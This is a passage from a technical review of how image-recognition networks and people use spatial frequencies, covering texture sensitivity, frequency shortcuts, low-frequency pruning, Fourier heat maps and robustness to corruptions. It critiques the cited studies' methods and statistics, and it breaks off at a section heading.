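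Lieber and colleagues found that people's sensitivity rose with spatial frequency because of the images, not because people process fine texture especially well. After they removed everything above about 23 cpi, sensitivity stayed the same over at least an eightfold range of image sizes, so people used the same features equally well at different frequencies on the retina. They also built a model observer, a calculation that detects structure directly from the texture statistics. Its sensitivity, like people's, doubled with each octave. Each octave up gives four times as many independent places in an image to measure local contrast, which halves the sampling error. People's efficiency, the squared ratio of human to model sensitivity, was 26.5% at 28 cpi and 14.2% at 113 cpi.

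This limits what one can infer from the narrow channel for object recognition. Critical band masking gave a channel 1.0 to 1.5 octaves wide, yet people extract texture structure from a much wider range of frequencies with only moderate changes in efficiency. The channel therefore describes which noise disrupts object naming, and doesn't imply that people are unable to use other frequencies. The texture task added no noise and didn't require naming. However, the blurred textures always kept their coarse content, so the experiment shows that fine detail is necessary for high sensitivity but not that it is sufficient.

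A network that separates structured texture from noise better with each added octave may still have no preference for fine detail, because the images alone predict that improvement. Comparing the network with the same model observer, as was done for people, would correct for this.

### Do brain-like networks see texture as people do?

De Paolis and colleagues tested whether networks that predict neurons well also judge textures as people do, using 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they sorted 5,640 texture photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of their Gram matrices, and compared the groups with 47 classes that people had named, such as "striped" or "scaly". The groups from the best layers shared about 2.7 bits of information with the named classes, compared with log₂ 47 ≈ 5.6 bits for a perfect match.

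They then compared these scores with Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict neural activity and behaviour in object recognition. The seven correlations ranged from −0.26 for V2 to −0.03 for behaviour, and none was significant, so the better brain models did not tend to have better texture groups. But the study included only 12 networks, five of them ResNets that differ just in depth. With a sample this small, the correlation of −0.13 for the overall score is compatible with a true value from about −0.65 to 0.48, so the study rules out a strong positive relation but not a moderate one.

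The mouse models are another reason to be cautious about such benchmarks. Two of the designs predicted neural activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.53, yet a linear probe could read a grating's orientation with 78% accuracy from one and 61% from the other. Lima and colleagues conclude that a good prediction score doesn't determine how a model represents an image.

De Paolis and colleagues also compared networks with people directly, in the study of VGG-19 and three transformers described earlier. On each trial, the 51 participants saw three textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The textures were grey versions of the photographs and of their three kinds of synthetic imitation. For the networks, the researchers measured how well an image's nearest neighbours in one set predicted its neighbours in another. Four kinds of texture form six pairs, and over these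 pairs the networks' scores correlated with human accuracy as follows:

| Model | Type | Correlation with people | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Transformer | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| iGPT | Transformer | 0.94 | 0.006 |
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 0.66 | 0.150 |

Each correlation rests on only six points, although many people took part. Three of the six pairs include the black-and-white Victor-Conte textures, which people easily distinguish from the other three kinds. A model can get a high correlation just by making the same distinction. If we treat the correlations as independent, the difference between 0.96 and 0.66 has a p value of about 0.16, so the advantage of the transformers is uncertain.

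Even a reliable difference would not show that the transformer design is responsible. VGG-19 is the only convolutional network in the comparison, and the models were also trained differently. The paper states that all four were trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a much larger set of captioned images, and DINOv2 also used a larger collection. Each model was represented by its best-matching layers, chosen from 49 in iGPT and 16 in VGG-19, so iGPT had more chances to match. De Paolis and colleagues acknowledge the lack of other convolutional networks and expect them to behave like VGG-19. Testing whether the transformer design is responsible would take several convolutional networks and several transformers trained on the same images with the same objective, and many more than six pairs of textures.

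## Finding frequency shortcuts in a training set

The frequencies a network relies on depend largely on its training images. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* by exchanging the low and high frequencies of every image in a dataset and training new networks on the result. They measured the margin in each frequency band, the size of the smallest change within that band that alters the network's classification. On ordinary ImageNet photographs and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. After the exchange, the pattern reversed, though not exactly. Because the network designs were the same, the change in the data must have caused the change in sensitivity.

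A network trained on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest quarter of their frequency components became insensitive to changes at the missing frequencies. It still classified 89.7% of the test images correctly.

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, explain how training selects frequencies in a simplified convolutional network with one filter layer, one output layer and no nonlinearities. The filter multiplies each spatial frequency by a number a, the output layer multiplies it by another number b, and the answer depends on the product ab. Reduced to a single frequency, early training follows

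da/dt = s·b and db/dt = s·a,

where s is the strength of the difference between the average images of the classes at that frequency. From small, equal starting values, ab grows as e^(2st). If s is twice as large at 10 cpi as at 40 cpi, the product at 10 cpi has grown 10,000-fold by the time the one at 40 cpi has grown 100-fold. Once the stronger frequency fits the labels, there is little error left to drive the weaker one. Pinson and colleagues call this the dominant frequency bias. The theory covers only linear networks, but their experiments suggest that deep ones behave similarly.

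### Planting a cue

In a real dataset nobody knows beforehand which frequencies separate the classes, so it helps to start with data in which the experimenter has put the difference there. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, used the simplest version, with two classes that differ in a single grating:

x = εyv + w.

Here y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, v is the grating scaled to unit length, and w is noise that contains every other grating but not v. In their 32 × 32 pixel images, with ε = 1 and a noise SD of 3, the cue has an energy of 1 and the noise has an energy of about 9 × 1,023 = 9,207. The cue is invisible, but the sign of the dot product of x and v always gives the right class.

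Most of the networks learned 10,000 such images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images depended strongly on the cue's frequency. Even DenseNet, a very large network, succeeded at only a few frequencies, and logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did better. Removing the pooling layers made performance much more even across frequencies. The architecture therefore limits which cues a network can learn, so a network that does not use a planted cue may have been unable to learn it.

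The same idea works on photographs:

1. Choose two classes and give each a band, such as the octaves around 14 and 56 cpi.
2. Add a fresh random-phase texture from the class's band to each training photograph, with equal contrast in both classes.
3. Train one network on these images and an identical one on the plain photographs.
4. Test both on unseen photographs with the right texture, with no texture, and with the other class's texture.

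A network that uses only the photographs' own content scores about the same in all three tests, while one that uses only the cue scores about 100%, 50% and 0%. Leaving the texture out is better than filtering its band, because a filter would also remove the photograph's own content in that band. Swapping the two bands between the classes and retraining shows whether the network favours one of them. Giving some training photographs the wrong texture can help show how reliable a cue has to be before the network uses it.

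### Four synthetic datasets

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, planted differences in whole bands. (This is a different Wang from the one who filtered CIFAR-10 at 12 cpi.) They divided the spectrum of a 32 × 32 image evenly into four bands, B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four datasets, one for each choice of a special band b:

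| Class | Frequencies come from | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The three bands other than b | Yes |
| C1 | The three bands other than b | No |
| C2 | All four bands | No |
| C3 | Only b | No |

Each image is a sum of at least eight gratings drawn from its class's bands, with lower frequencies more likely, as in photographs. The fixed pattern is a set of eight diagonal gratings that the other classes lack, two in each band.

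During the first 500 training steps, a ResNet-18 generally recognised class C3 best, followed by C0. This was true in all four datasets, including the one where C3 contained only the highest frequencies. The networks thus first learned the features that most clearly distinguished a class, whether coarse or fine.

Wang and colleagues then removed two of the four bands from the test images. In the datasets with b = B1 and b = B4, accuracy on C2 changed by only one percentage point, although C2 has energy in all four bands. They interpret this as a shortcut, but the result can also be read another way. An image belongs to C2 if it contains b and at least one other band, since C1 lacks b and C3 contains only b. If b was among the two remaining bands, those bands held all the information needed to identify C2, and the network had no better rule to learn.

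### Spectral bias is about a different frequency

Many papers state that networks learn low frequencies first, which seems to contradict the result for C3. The statement comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) and concerns how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. In the paper's main experiment, the input was a single number between 0 and 1 rather than an image, and the network had to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles over that range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had up to ten times the amplitude.

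Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish the two meanings as image frequency and response frequency. Two made-up functions show how independent they are:

- f(x) = the amplitude of a 100 cpi grating in the image. The output rises in a straight line with the amplitude, so f is as smooth as a function can be, but it depends only on very fine detail.
- f(x) = sin(1,000 × the mean brightness of the image). The output flips back and forth with tiny changes in brightness, so f has a high response frequency, but it depends only on the coarsest property an image has.

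Spectral bias predicts that a network would learn the first function more easily than the second. It is not evidence that networks rely more on coarse image structure than on fine detail.

The two frequencies are nevertheless connected in practice. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, disturbed the training labels of CIFAR-10 by an amount that depended on the image,

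S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πk⟨x, v⟩)),

and tested how readily networks picked up the disturbance. The number k sets the response frequency, and v can be a grating of any spatial frequency. Networks learned S most easily when v was one of the low spatial frequencies that dominate natural images. A likely reason is that photographs differ most from one another in their coarse components, so there is more variation for the network to learn from.

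### Searching for shortcuts in photographs

To find candidates in real datasets, Wang and colleagues compare the average amplitude spectra of the classes. If E_i(u, v) is the average amplitude of class i at one grating, their measure is

ADCS_i(u, v) = Σ_{j ≠ i} sign(E_i(u, v) − E_j(u, v)).

With ten classes, the measure ranges from −9, where every other class has more energy at that frequency, to +9, where every other class has less. In ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset, zebras had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had unusually low energy at almost all frequencies. Networks learned both classes early. However, the measure uses only the sign of each difference, so an excess of 1% counts as much as a tenfold one. It also ignores phase and how much the images within a class vary. Wang and colleagues advise against using it to predict what a network will learn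 first.

Their test of an actual network works as follows:

1. Take the test images of one class, remove a single frequency from all colour channels and record how much the network's error rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and keep the 5% whose removal raises the error most. This set is the class's dominant frequency map.
3. Reduce all test images, from every class, to these frequencies.
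4. Count how many images of the class the network still recognises (the true positive rate) and how many others it assigns to the class (the false positive rate).

They speak of a shortcut when both rates are high. ImageNet-10 has 50 test images per class, which makes it possible to work out how often the network was right when it named the class:

| Network and class | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct when it named the class |
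|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 80% | 12% | 43% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 54% | 19% | 24% |
| ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 80% | 4% | 71% |
| ResNet-18 trained with altered textures, Siamese cat | 98% | 55% | 17% |

The last row is the most extreme, but it is weak evidence for a shortcut. The network classified more than half of the images of other classes as Siamese cats, so this may be its default output for images that contain so little. A control could keep random sets of frequencies with the same number and total power as those in the map. If the network still outputs "Siamese cat", the result depends little on which frequencies the map selects.

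Another weakness of the search is that it scores one frequency at a time. If either of two frequencies is enough for recognition, removing only one does no harm, so both get a low score. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore score whole sets. They divide the spectrum into large patches, draw random selections of 60% of them, and keep the selections with the lowest error for each class. They then repeat the search within those selections, using smaller patches. After six rounds, 0.6⁶ ≈ 5% of the frequencies remain. On ImageNet-10, this method found sets with a true positive rate of at least 60% for six classes, compared with two for the older method. The rate for airliners rose from 8% to 88%. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method.

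The new method evaluates each class by its true positive rate alone, which makes the problem of default answers worse. The strongest shortcut it found was for "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% after the filter had removed about 95% of their frequencies. The network may rely on the mesh, or the search, which had many filters to choose from, may have found one that makes any photograph look like a mesh.

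### Do the shortcuts carry over to unfamiliar images?

In one of two transfer tests, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a vision transformer images filtered with the maps of the ResNet-18 trained on altered textures. The transformer recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships. They take this as a sign that networks share shortcuts. That is plausible for Siamese cats, but the ResNet-18 itself recognised only 6% of the container ships from the same frequencies, so it had no shortcut there for the transformer to share.

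They also built ImageNet-SCT, a test set of paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions in ten related classes. Horses replace zebras, tabby cats replace Siamese cats, and fishing vessels replace container ships. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes should fail on horses, but one that recognises container ships by their texture may succeed on fishing vessels and appear to generalise.

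The six networks did fail on horses, with 0 to 6% correct, but they failed equally whether their zebra shortcut had been strong (a true positive rate of 80%) or almost absent (6%). A network that doesn't label a horse as a zebra has also arguably made no mistake. Five of the six networks scored above their average on fishing vessels, as predicted. The paper reports the same for tabby cats, but in its results only one network scored above its average on them, by less than half a percentage point.

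The 2025 results on full ImageNet are more informative. Networks did better on classes with a shortcut than on the rest when the test photographs were newly collected or had noise, blur or weather effects. These classes were also easier in the ordinary test, so this advantage alone is weak evidence that the shortcuts helped. But networks did worse on them than on the rest when tested on renditions such as cartoons and toys, which lack the usual texture. The frequencies were therefore useful for recognizing a class as long as its texture was preserved. CCT, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers, had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, yet it was 9 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on distorted photographs and about equally accurate on clean ones. A network can recognize a class from a small set of frequencies without this being a fault. The set is a shortcut in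 the sense used here only if it misleads the network outside its training data, and a dominant frequency map can't show whether it does.

### Removing low frequencies and training again

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) retrained the network rather than only filtering its test images. They studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more than outlines, such as identifying tissue types under the microscope (SPIDER-Colorectal), fabrics (TextileNet), ground surfaces (GTOS) and AI-generated images.

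They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes each colour channel as a sum of patterns

cos(π(2x + 1)p / 2N) · cos(π(2y + 1)q / 2N).

p and q count half-cycles, so a pattern with p = 16 and q = 0 completes 8 cycles across the image. Coefficients with the same sum p + q form a diagonal, and the method removes whole diagonals. Diagonal d contains frequencies from about 0.35d to 0.5d cpi, and diagonal 0 is the channel's mean. On fabrics, the best result came from removing the first 17 diagonals (0 to 16), which contain only 153 of the 50,176 coefficients and reach no higher than 8 cpi.

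They removed diagonals from both the training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch for each number of diagonals removed. They also took already trained networks and, without retraining them, removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. They defined each diagonal's contribution as the resulting drop in accuracy. Contributions were concentrated in the first few diagonals on the texture tasks, but spread more evenly on CIFAR-10.

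Removing low frequencies and retraining raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on the texture tasks, compared with 0.6 on CIFAR-10. The gains appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of four networks and three tasks, with the two vision transformers on fabrics as the exceptions. Higher frequencies then contributed more. Removing middle or high frequencies made little difference.

The gains from pruning were larger on altered images. Fog lowered the unpruned networks' accuracy by up to 70 points, and pruning recovered up to 40 of those points. Under blur, pruning raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects against different backgrounds, pruning raised accuracy by 8 points on one background missing from the training set and by 4 on another.

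Fog consists mostly of low frequencies, and the pruning came after the fog, so the filter removed much of the fog from the test images. Some of the 40 points therefore come from cleaner images rather than from a network that had learned better features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Şirin and colleagues also tested large pretrained models by fitting a linear classifier to their fixed outputs:

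| Model | Task | Effect of removing low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (86 million parameters) | Ground surfaces | Ordinary accuracy up by as much as 1.5 points, accuracy on altered images by 4 |
| DINOv3 (840 million) | Ground surfaces | Stable at first, then falling |
| CLIP (151 million) | Ground surfaces | Sharp drop |
| Hibou-L (300 million, trained on tissue) | Tissue | Stable at first, then falling |
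| CONCH (307 million, trained on tissue and text) | Tissue | Sharp drop |

On tissue, a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters, trained on pruned images, reached 88%, ahead of CONCH (82%) and close to Hibou-L (90%). CLIP's drop fits the earlier finding that its embeddings hardly change when an ordinary photograph loses its fine detail, but it doesn't show that the low frequencies were useful for the task. Unlike the ResNet-50, CLIP's frozen layers had not been trained on pruned images, so CLIP may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. DINOv3 and DINOv2 differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't confirm the paper's suggestion that DINOv3 did better because of its size.

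### Are the low frequencies background cues?

Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features such as shading or camera effects. Their own accuracies, averaged over several training settings, point to something simpler:

| Task and network | Nothing removed | Only the channel means removed | Best of up to 8 diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50 (SGD training) | 69.0% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
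| Ground surfaces, ResNet-50 (Adam training) | 69.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Tissue, vision transformer | 78.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Ground surfaces, vision transformer | 57.5% | 60.7% | 62.1% |

In the first three rows, about nine tenths of the gain came from removing the first diagonal. This subtracts each image's average red, green and blue but leaves all shading and background structure in place. The shortcut is therefore mostly overall colour and brightness, which depend on exposure, white balance or, in tissue, the stain. That fits "camera effects" but not "background", and these images have hardly any background because tissue or ground fills the frame. Randomly changing brightness and colour during training might work about as well as pruning, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

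A test with smaller DCT blocks doesn't support the background explanation. Pruning worked less well when they divided the image into blocks of, for example, 8 × 8 pixels, and they argue that small blocks capture wide background cues only partially. But setting the mean of every 8 × 8 block to zero removes practically all smooth shading, along with much useful structure up to about 14 cpi. Losing that structure more likely explains the lower accuracy.

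The background explanation is more plausible for fabrics, where the photographs show people wearing the garments, and for NICO++. One could test it by cutting out the object and placing it on uniform grey in both the training and test images. If the low frequencies matter because of the background, pruning should no longer help with these images.

The accuracy contributions need a similar correction. The lowest diagonal contributed 28 points on ground surfaces and 24 on tissue, but removing it darkens the image just as an uncorrected high-pass mask does, which may explain part of the loss. The retrained networks avoid this problem because each had normalisation constants fitted to its pruned images. Replacing each image's mean with the average mean of the training set would measure reliance on colour without making the image as unusual. Most of the methods in earlier sections ignore the mean,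 so they would not detect this shortcut.

### Telling a shortcut from useful information

If training and test images come from the same source, a cue that predicts the class in one set also predicts it in the other, and removing it cannot improve an ideal learner. So if pruning helps, either the network learned to rely on the cue instead of better ones, or the cue differs between the two sets, for instance because the photographs come from different places or days. A small classifier trained only on the removed coefficients (three numbers per image for the first diagonal) can distinguish these cases. The cue does not carry over if the classifier does well on the training images but poorly on the test images, whereas good results on both show that the cue does predict the class.

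The main test is still to retrain without the band and measure accuracy on ordinary images and on images where the suspected cue no longer goes with the class:

| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | A shortcut that crowded out better features |
| Falls slightly | Rises | Useful information that fails easily |
| Falls | Falls | Information the network needs |
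| Stays the same | Stays the same | Redundant |

Ground surfaces belong in the first row. Galaxy and satellite images, which Şirin and colleagues also tested, belong in the second, because pruning lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1 point but raised accuracy on altered images by up to 3 to 7 points. The shifted images have to keep their own low frequencies in some form, or the filter may remove the shift along with the cue, as it did with fog. Swapping the cue between classes avoids that problem. For the ground surfaces, that would mean giving each test photograph the average colour of another class and counting how many of the network's answers match that class.

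## Predicting failure under distribution shift

If a network is more sensitive to some frequency bands than to others, its sensitivities should help predict where it will fail. A distribution shift should do the most harm when it changes images in the bands to which the network is most sensitive. In its simplest form, the prediction is a weighted sum:

overlap = Σ_b s_b · p_b.

Here s_b is the network's sensitivity to band b, and p_b is the share of the shift's energy that lies in that band. The following numbers are invented to show how the score works:

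| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of an ordinary network | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity after training on noisy images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Energy shares of noise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Energy shares of fog | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For the ordinary network, noise scores 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.63 = 0.75 and fog scores 0.16 + 0.075 + 0.045 = 0.28, so noise should hurt it more. For the network trained on noise, noise scores 0.26 and fog scores 0.39, so fog should hurt it more.

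Energy shares don't measure how strong a shift is. If the fog has three times the total energy of the noise, its score for the ordinary network rises to 0.84, above the noise's score. The sum also assumes that the effects of separate bands add up. An experimenter can check this by using two noise bands at once, as in critical band masking.

### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map measures the sensitivities one grating at a time. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* gives the procedure:

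1. Choose a pair (i, j) and make the grating U_ij with i cycles across the width and j across the height, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add it to a test photograph X, giving X + r·v·U_ij. The number v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random, drawn separately for each colour channel.
3. Do this for many photographs and record the error rate.
4. Repeat for every pair (i, j), and plot the error rates as colours with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

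Averaging the rise in error around each ring of the map gives one sensitivity per band.

The strength v was 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. Dividing by the image width gives RMS contrasts of 4/32 ≈ 0.13 and 15.7/224 ≈ 0.07, so the two maps are not directly comparable. The random signs also make three quarters of the gratings coloured, because all three channels get the same sign only one time in four. Using one sign for all channels would limit the test to brightness.

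The published ImageNet maps show only the central 63 × 63 pairs, which reach 31 cpi along each axis. They omit everything from 31 to 112 cpi, so readers can mistake their outer region for high frequencies. The maps may have been restricted to limit computation. Opposite pairs describe the same grating, so the central square contains 1,985 different gratings, and testing each on all 50,000 validation photographs takes about 99 million classifications. Using 500 photographs reduces this to about a million.

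An ordinary network was very sensitive to gratings at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, or adversarial training, made networks much more resistant at higher frequencies and slightly less resistant at the lowest ones. In a second test on CIFAR-10, which used strong noise with at most one cycle along each axis, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

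### The spectra of common corruptions

Predicting failure also requires knowing the spectrum of the shift. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are standard benchmarks that apply synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to test photographs at five severities. Each corrupted image C(X) has a clean original X, so one can measure a corruption's spectrum by taking the Fourier transform of C(X) − X and averaging its amplitude over many photographs. The energy of fog and contrast changes is concentrated at low frequencies. Noise has a far larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does.

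The 2019 paper also reduces each spectrum to one number, the share of energy that passes a high-pass filter. On a 32 × 32 grid, the filter keeps only gratings with at least 3 cycles along both axes, so white noise scores 27²/32² = 71%. A vertical grating of 15 cpi counts as low-frequency because it has no cycles along the vertical axis. Measuring energy in rings, as in the earlier sections, avoids this problem.

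The name of a corruption can be wrong, so it is important to measure the spectrum of the finished images. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) found that their software had mixed up two ways of ordering Fourier coefficients. The function called "low-band noise" added high-frequency noise, and the one called "high-band noise" added low-frequency noise. Their results still held because they had sorted the perturbations by measured spectrum.

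### Noise training helps against noise and hurts in fog

The heat maps suggest that noise training should help against noise and hurt in fog. The accuracies in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* agree:

| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
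| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 50.9% | 57.4% |

Under contrast change, the adversarially trained network loses 10 points of accuracy and the ordinary network loses 14. The adversarially trained network still scores lower, but only because it starts from a lower clean accuracy, so its score doesn't show that it is more sensitive to contrast. Under fog, it loses 15 points and the ordinary network only 6, as predicted.

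Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found the same trade-off with a different method. They penalised rapid variation in the outputs of a network's first layer, which made the network more robust to high-frequency corruptions but less robust to changes in brightness, contrast and fog. To address this, they averaged the predictions of two networks, one trained for high-frequency corruptions and one for low-frequency corruptions.

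Some training methods can avoid this trade-off. AutoAugment, which trains a network on images altered in various ways, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under every kind of noise, and also raised it to 94.6% in fog and 95.3% under contrast change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, report a similar result for a newer type of model. They trained small DINOv2 models on 100 ImageNet classes and added noise to only one square patch of each training image. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 48.7% under Gaussian noise, and by about 2 points each in fog and under contrast change. Perhaps the network still uses some fine detail because the rest of each training image is clean.

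Combining the patches with a first training stage on shrunken images raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 46.8% to 52.9%, although a Fourier heat map showed more errors in part of the middle-to-high frequency range. On all of ImageNet with a larger model, the advantage disappeared, with average errors of 56.7% for the new method and 56.5% for the standard one. The main benefit there was the shorter training time.

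### When the spectrum gives the wrong answer

A network's robustness to fog depends on more than fog's spectrum. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* tested this by training a network on "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog at every frequency but random phases. The network became more resistant to low-frequency gratings, but it was less accurate than the ordinary network on benchmark fog at every severity. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

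The paper suggests that photographs have so much of their content at low frequencies that a network can't easily learn to ignore them. There may be a second reason, which is easiest to see for contrast. Lowering the contrast of a photograph to a fraction c of its original value changes it by

C(X) − X = −(1 − c)(X − mean of X).

This difference is a weakened negative of the photograph, so its spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's and counts as "low-frequency" only because photographs do. A contrast change reduces every grating's amplitude by the same fraction, so it does not single out coarse structure as low-frequency noise does. Blur also removes content, whereas a heat map measures the effect of adding it. As the sections on filtering and masking showed, a network can tolerate one of removal and addition but fail under the other.

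The overlap score should therefore work best for corruptions that add something unrelated to the image, such as sensor noise. For blur and contrast changes, weakening each band is a better way to measure sensitivity than adding gratings to it.

Removing low frequencies before the network can also help in fog. Training an ImageNet network with a high-pass filter in front of it that removed only the mean and the exactly vertical and horizontal gratings raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under contrast change. (The paper states that high-pass filtering lowers accuracy on all corruptions, but this is true only of its CIFAR-10 results.) The pruning experiments of Şirin and colleagues had a similar result in fog, and here too the filter may simply remove some of the fog.

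### An overlap score for vision-language models

Bucarelli and colleagues turned the idea into a score for models that answer questions about images. They took the attention that the words of a question pay to each patch of the image, arranged it as a small map, and computed the map's power spectrum. Scaled to sum to 1, this gives a weight W(ω) for each band ω. If ΔF(ω) is the energy of the image change in that band, the score is

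S = Σ_ω W(ω) · ΔF(ω).

One predictor of volatility takes none of its parameters from the tested model's behaviour. Volatility is the average size of the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when the image is perturbed. The tests covered two sizes of Qwen3-VL on two datasets, GQA (photographs) and CLEVR (computer-drawn scenes). Each combination of model and dataset used 500 images, eight questions per image and 78 perturbation settings, for a total of 312,000 measurements.

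| Model and dataset | Correlation between score and volatility | Share of variance explained | Correlation with the image and perturbation held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GQA | 0.26 | 7% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 0.33 | 11% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CLEVR | 0.39 | 15% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CLEVR | 0.42 | 17% | 0.38 |

The correlation was 0.34 on LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, a model from another family. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the score leaves most of the variation unexplained and is too weak to predict how a model will handle a particular image.

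Even the modest correlations are hard to attribute to frequency. ΔF is not scaled to sum to 1, so stronger perturbations get higher scores whatever their spectrum, and they usually do more harm. The last column avoids this problem by comparing the eight questions about the same perturbed image. But four of those questions were wordier versions of the other four, and the extra words brought the probability of the correct answer close to 1, where it has less room to change. Wording could therefore affect both the attention map and the volatility, producing a correlation even if frequency plays no role.

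The score also pairs attention and image bands that cover different frequencies. The attention map for a GQA photograph has 12 × 16 patches, so it can't vary by more than 8 cycles per image (cpi) along its longer side, while a photograph 500 pixels wide has detail up to 250 cpi. The score divides both ranges into the same number of bands and pairs them in order, so its top band multiplies variation in attention at about 8 cpi by image changes above 200 cpi.

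The paper also concludes that high-frequency perturbations are the least harmful, because they caused the smallest changes in three of the four runs. But that category contains only about 12,000 measurements per run. With 500 images and eight questions, that is equivalent to 3 of the 78 settings, which may be a single kind of noise at three severities. The finding that 76% of cases were low-frequency likewise describes the perturbations the researchers chose rather than those that cameras produce.

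A fairer test of an overlap score would:

- measure the sensitivities and the spectrum of the shift in the same cpi bands, on the array that enters the network
- compare the score's predictions with those from total energy alone and from clean accuracy alone
- hold the energy constant across perturbations, or include it as a separate predictor
- use corruptions that played no part in choosing the bands or weights.

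### Do robust networks rely on low frequencies?

Another approach is to compare many networks and check whether the robust ones have something in common. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, did this with hybrid images, which combine the frequencies of one photograph below a mixing frequency with those of a second photograph above it. As the mixing frequency rises, the network switches from naming the second photograph to naming the first, and the reversal frequency is the point where both answers are equally likely. A low reversal frequency means that the network relies on coarse content even when the image contains little of it.

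They first tested a ResNet-18 trained to make its internal representations resemble recordings from mouse V1. On grey CIFAR-10 images, its reversal frequency was 5.9 cpi, compared with 8.4 cpi for an ordinary ResNet-18. The mouse-trained network was also more robust to attacks and corruptions, especially high-frequency ones. On colour CIFAR-10, they then compared six ordinary networks with nine that other researchers had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. All nine had lower reversal frequencies and were more accurate on the corrupted images.

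Simply blurring the input to a ResNet-18 gave comparable robustness. The blur had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude at 4 cpi in a 32-pixel image. Because the blur removes fine detail, this result supports the idea that low-frequency reliance contributes to robustness. But as the standard deviation increased from 1 to 3 pixels, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell, so too much low-frequency reliance reduces robustness.

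On ImageNet, the pattern was less clear. As on CIFAR-10, the six networks trained against corruptions had lower reversal frequencies and were more robust than the ordinary network. The two adversarially trained networks also had lower reversal frequencies but were less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' low accuracy on clean images, and suggest that some robust features of larger images may not be coarse.

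Whether a network counts as "more robust" also depends on the measure. In the CIFAR-10 table above, adversarial training raises average accuracy under corruption from 77.3% to 81.0%. The same paper reports the mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by that of the ordinary network before averaging. The ordinary network scores 100 by definition, and the adversarially trained one scored 108, which is worse. The ordinary network's error under brightness changes is only 5%, so a rise to 13% multiplies it by 2.6 and weighs heavily in the average.

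### A test on 48 networks of the same design

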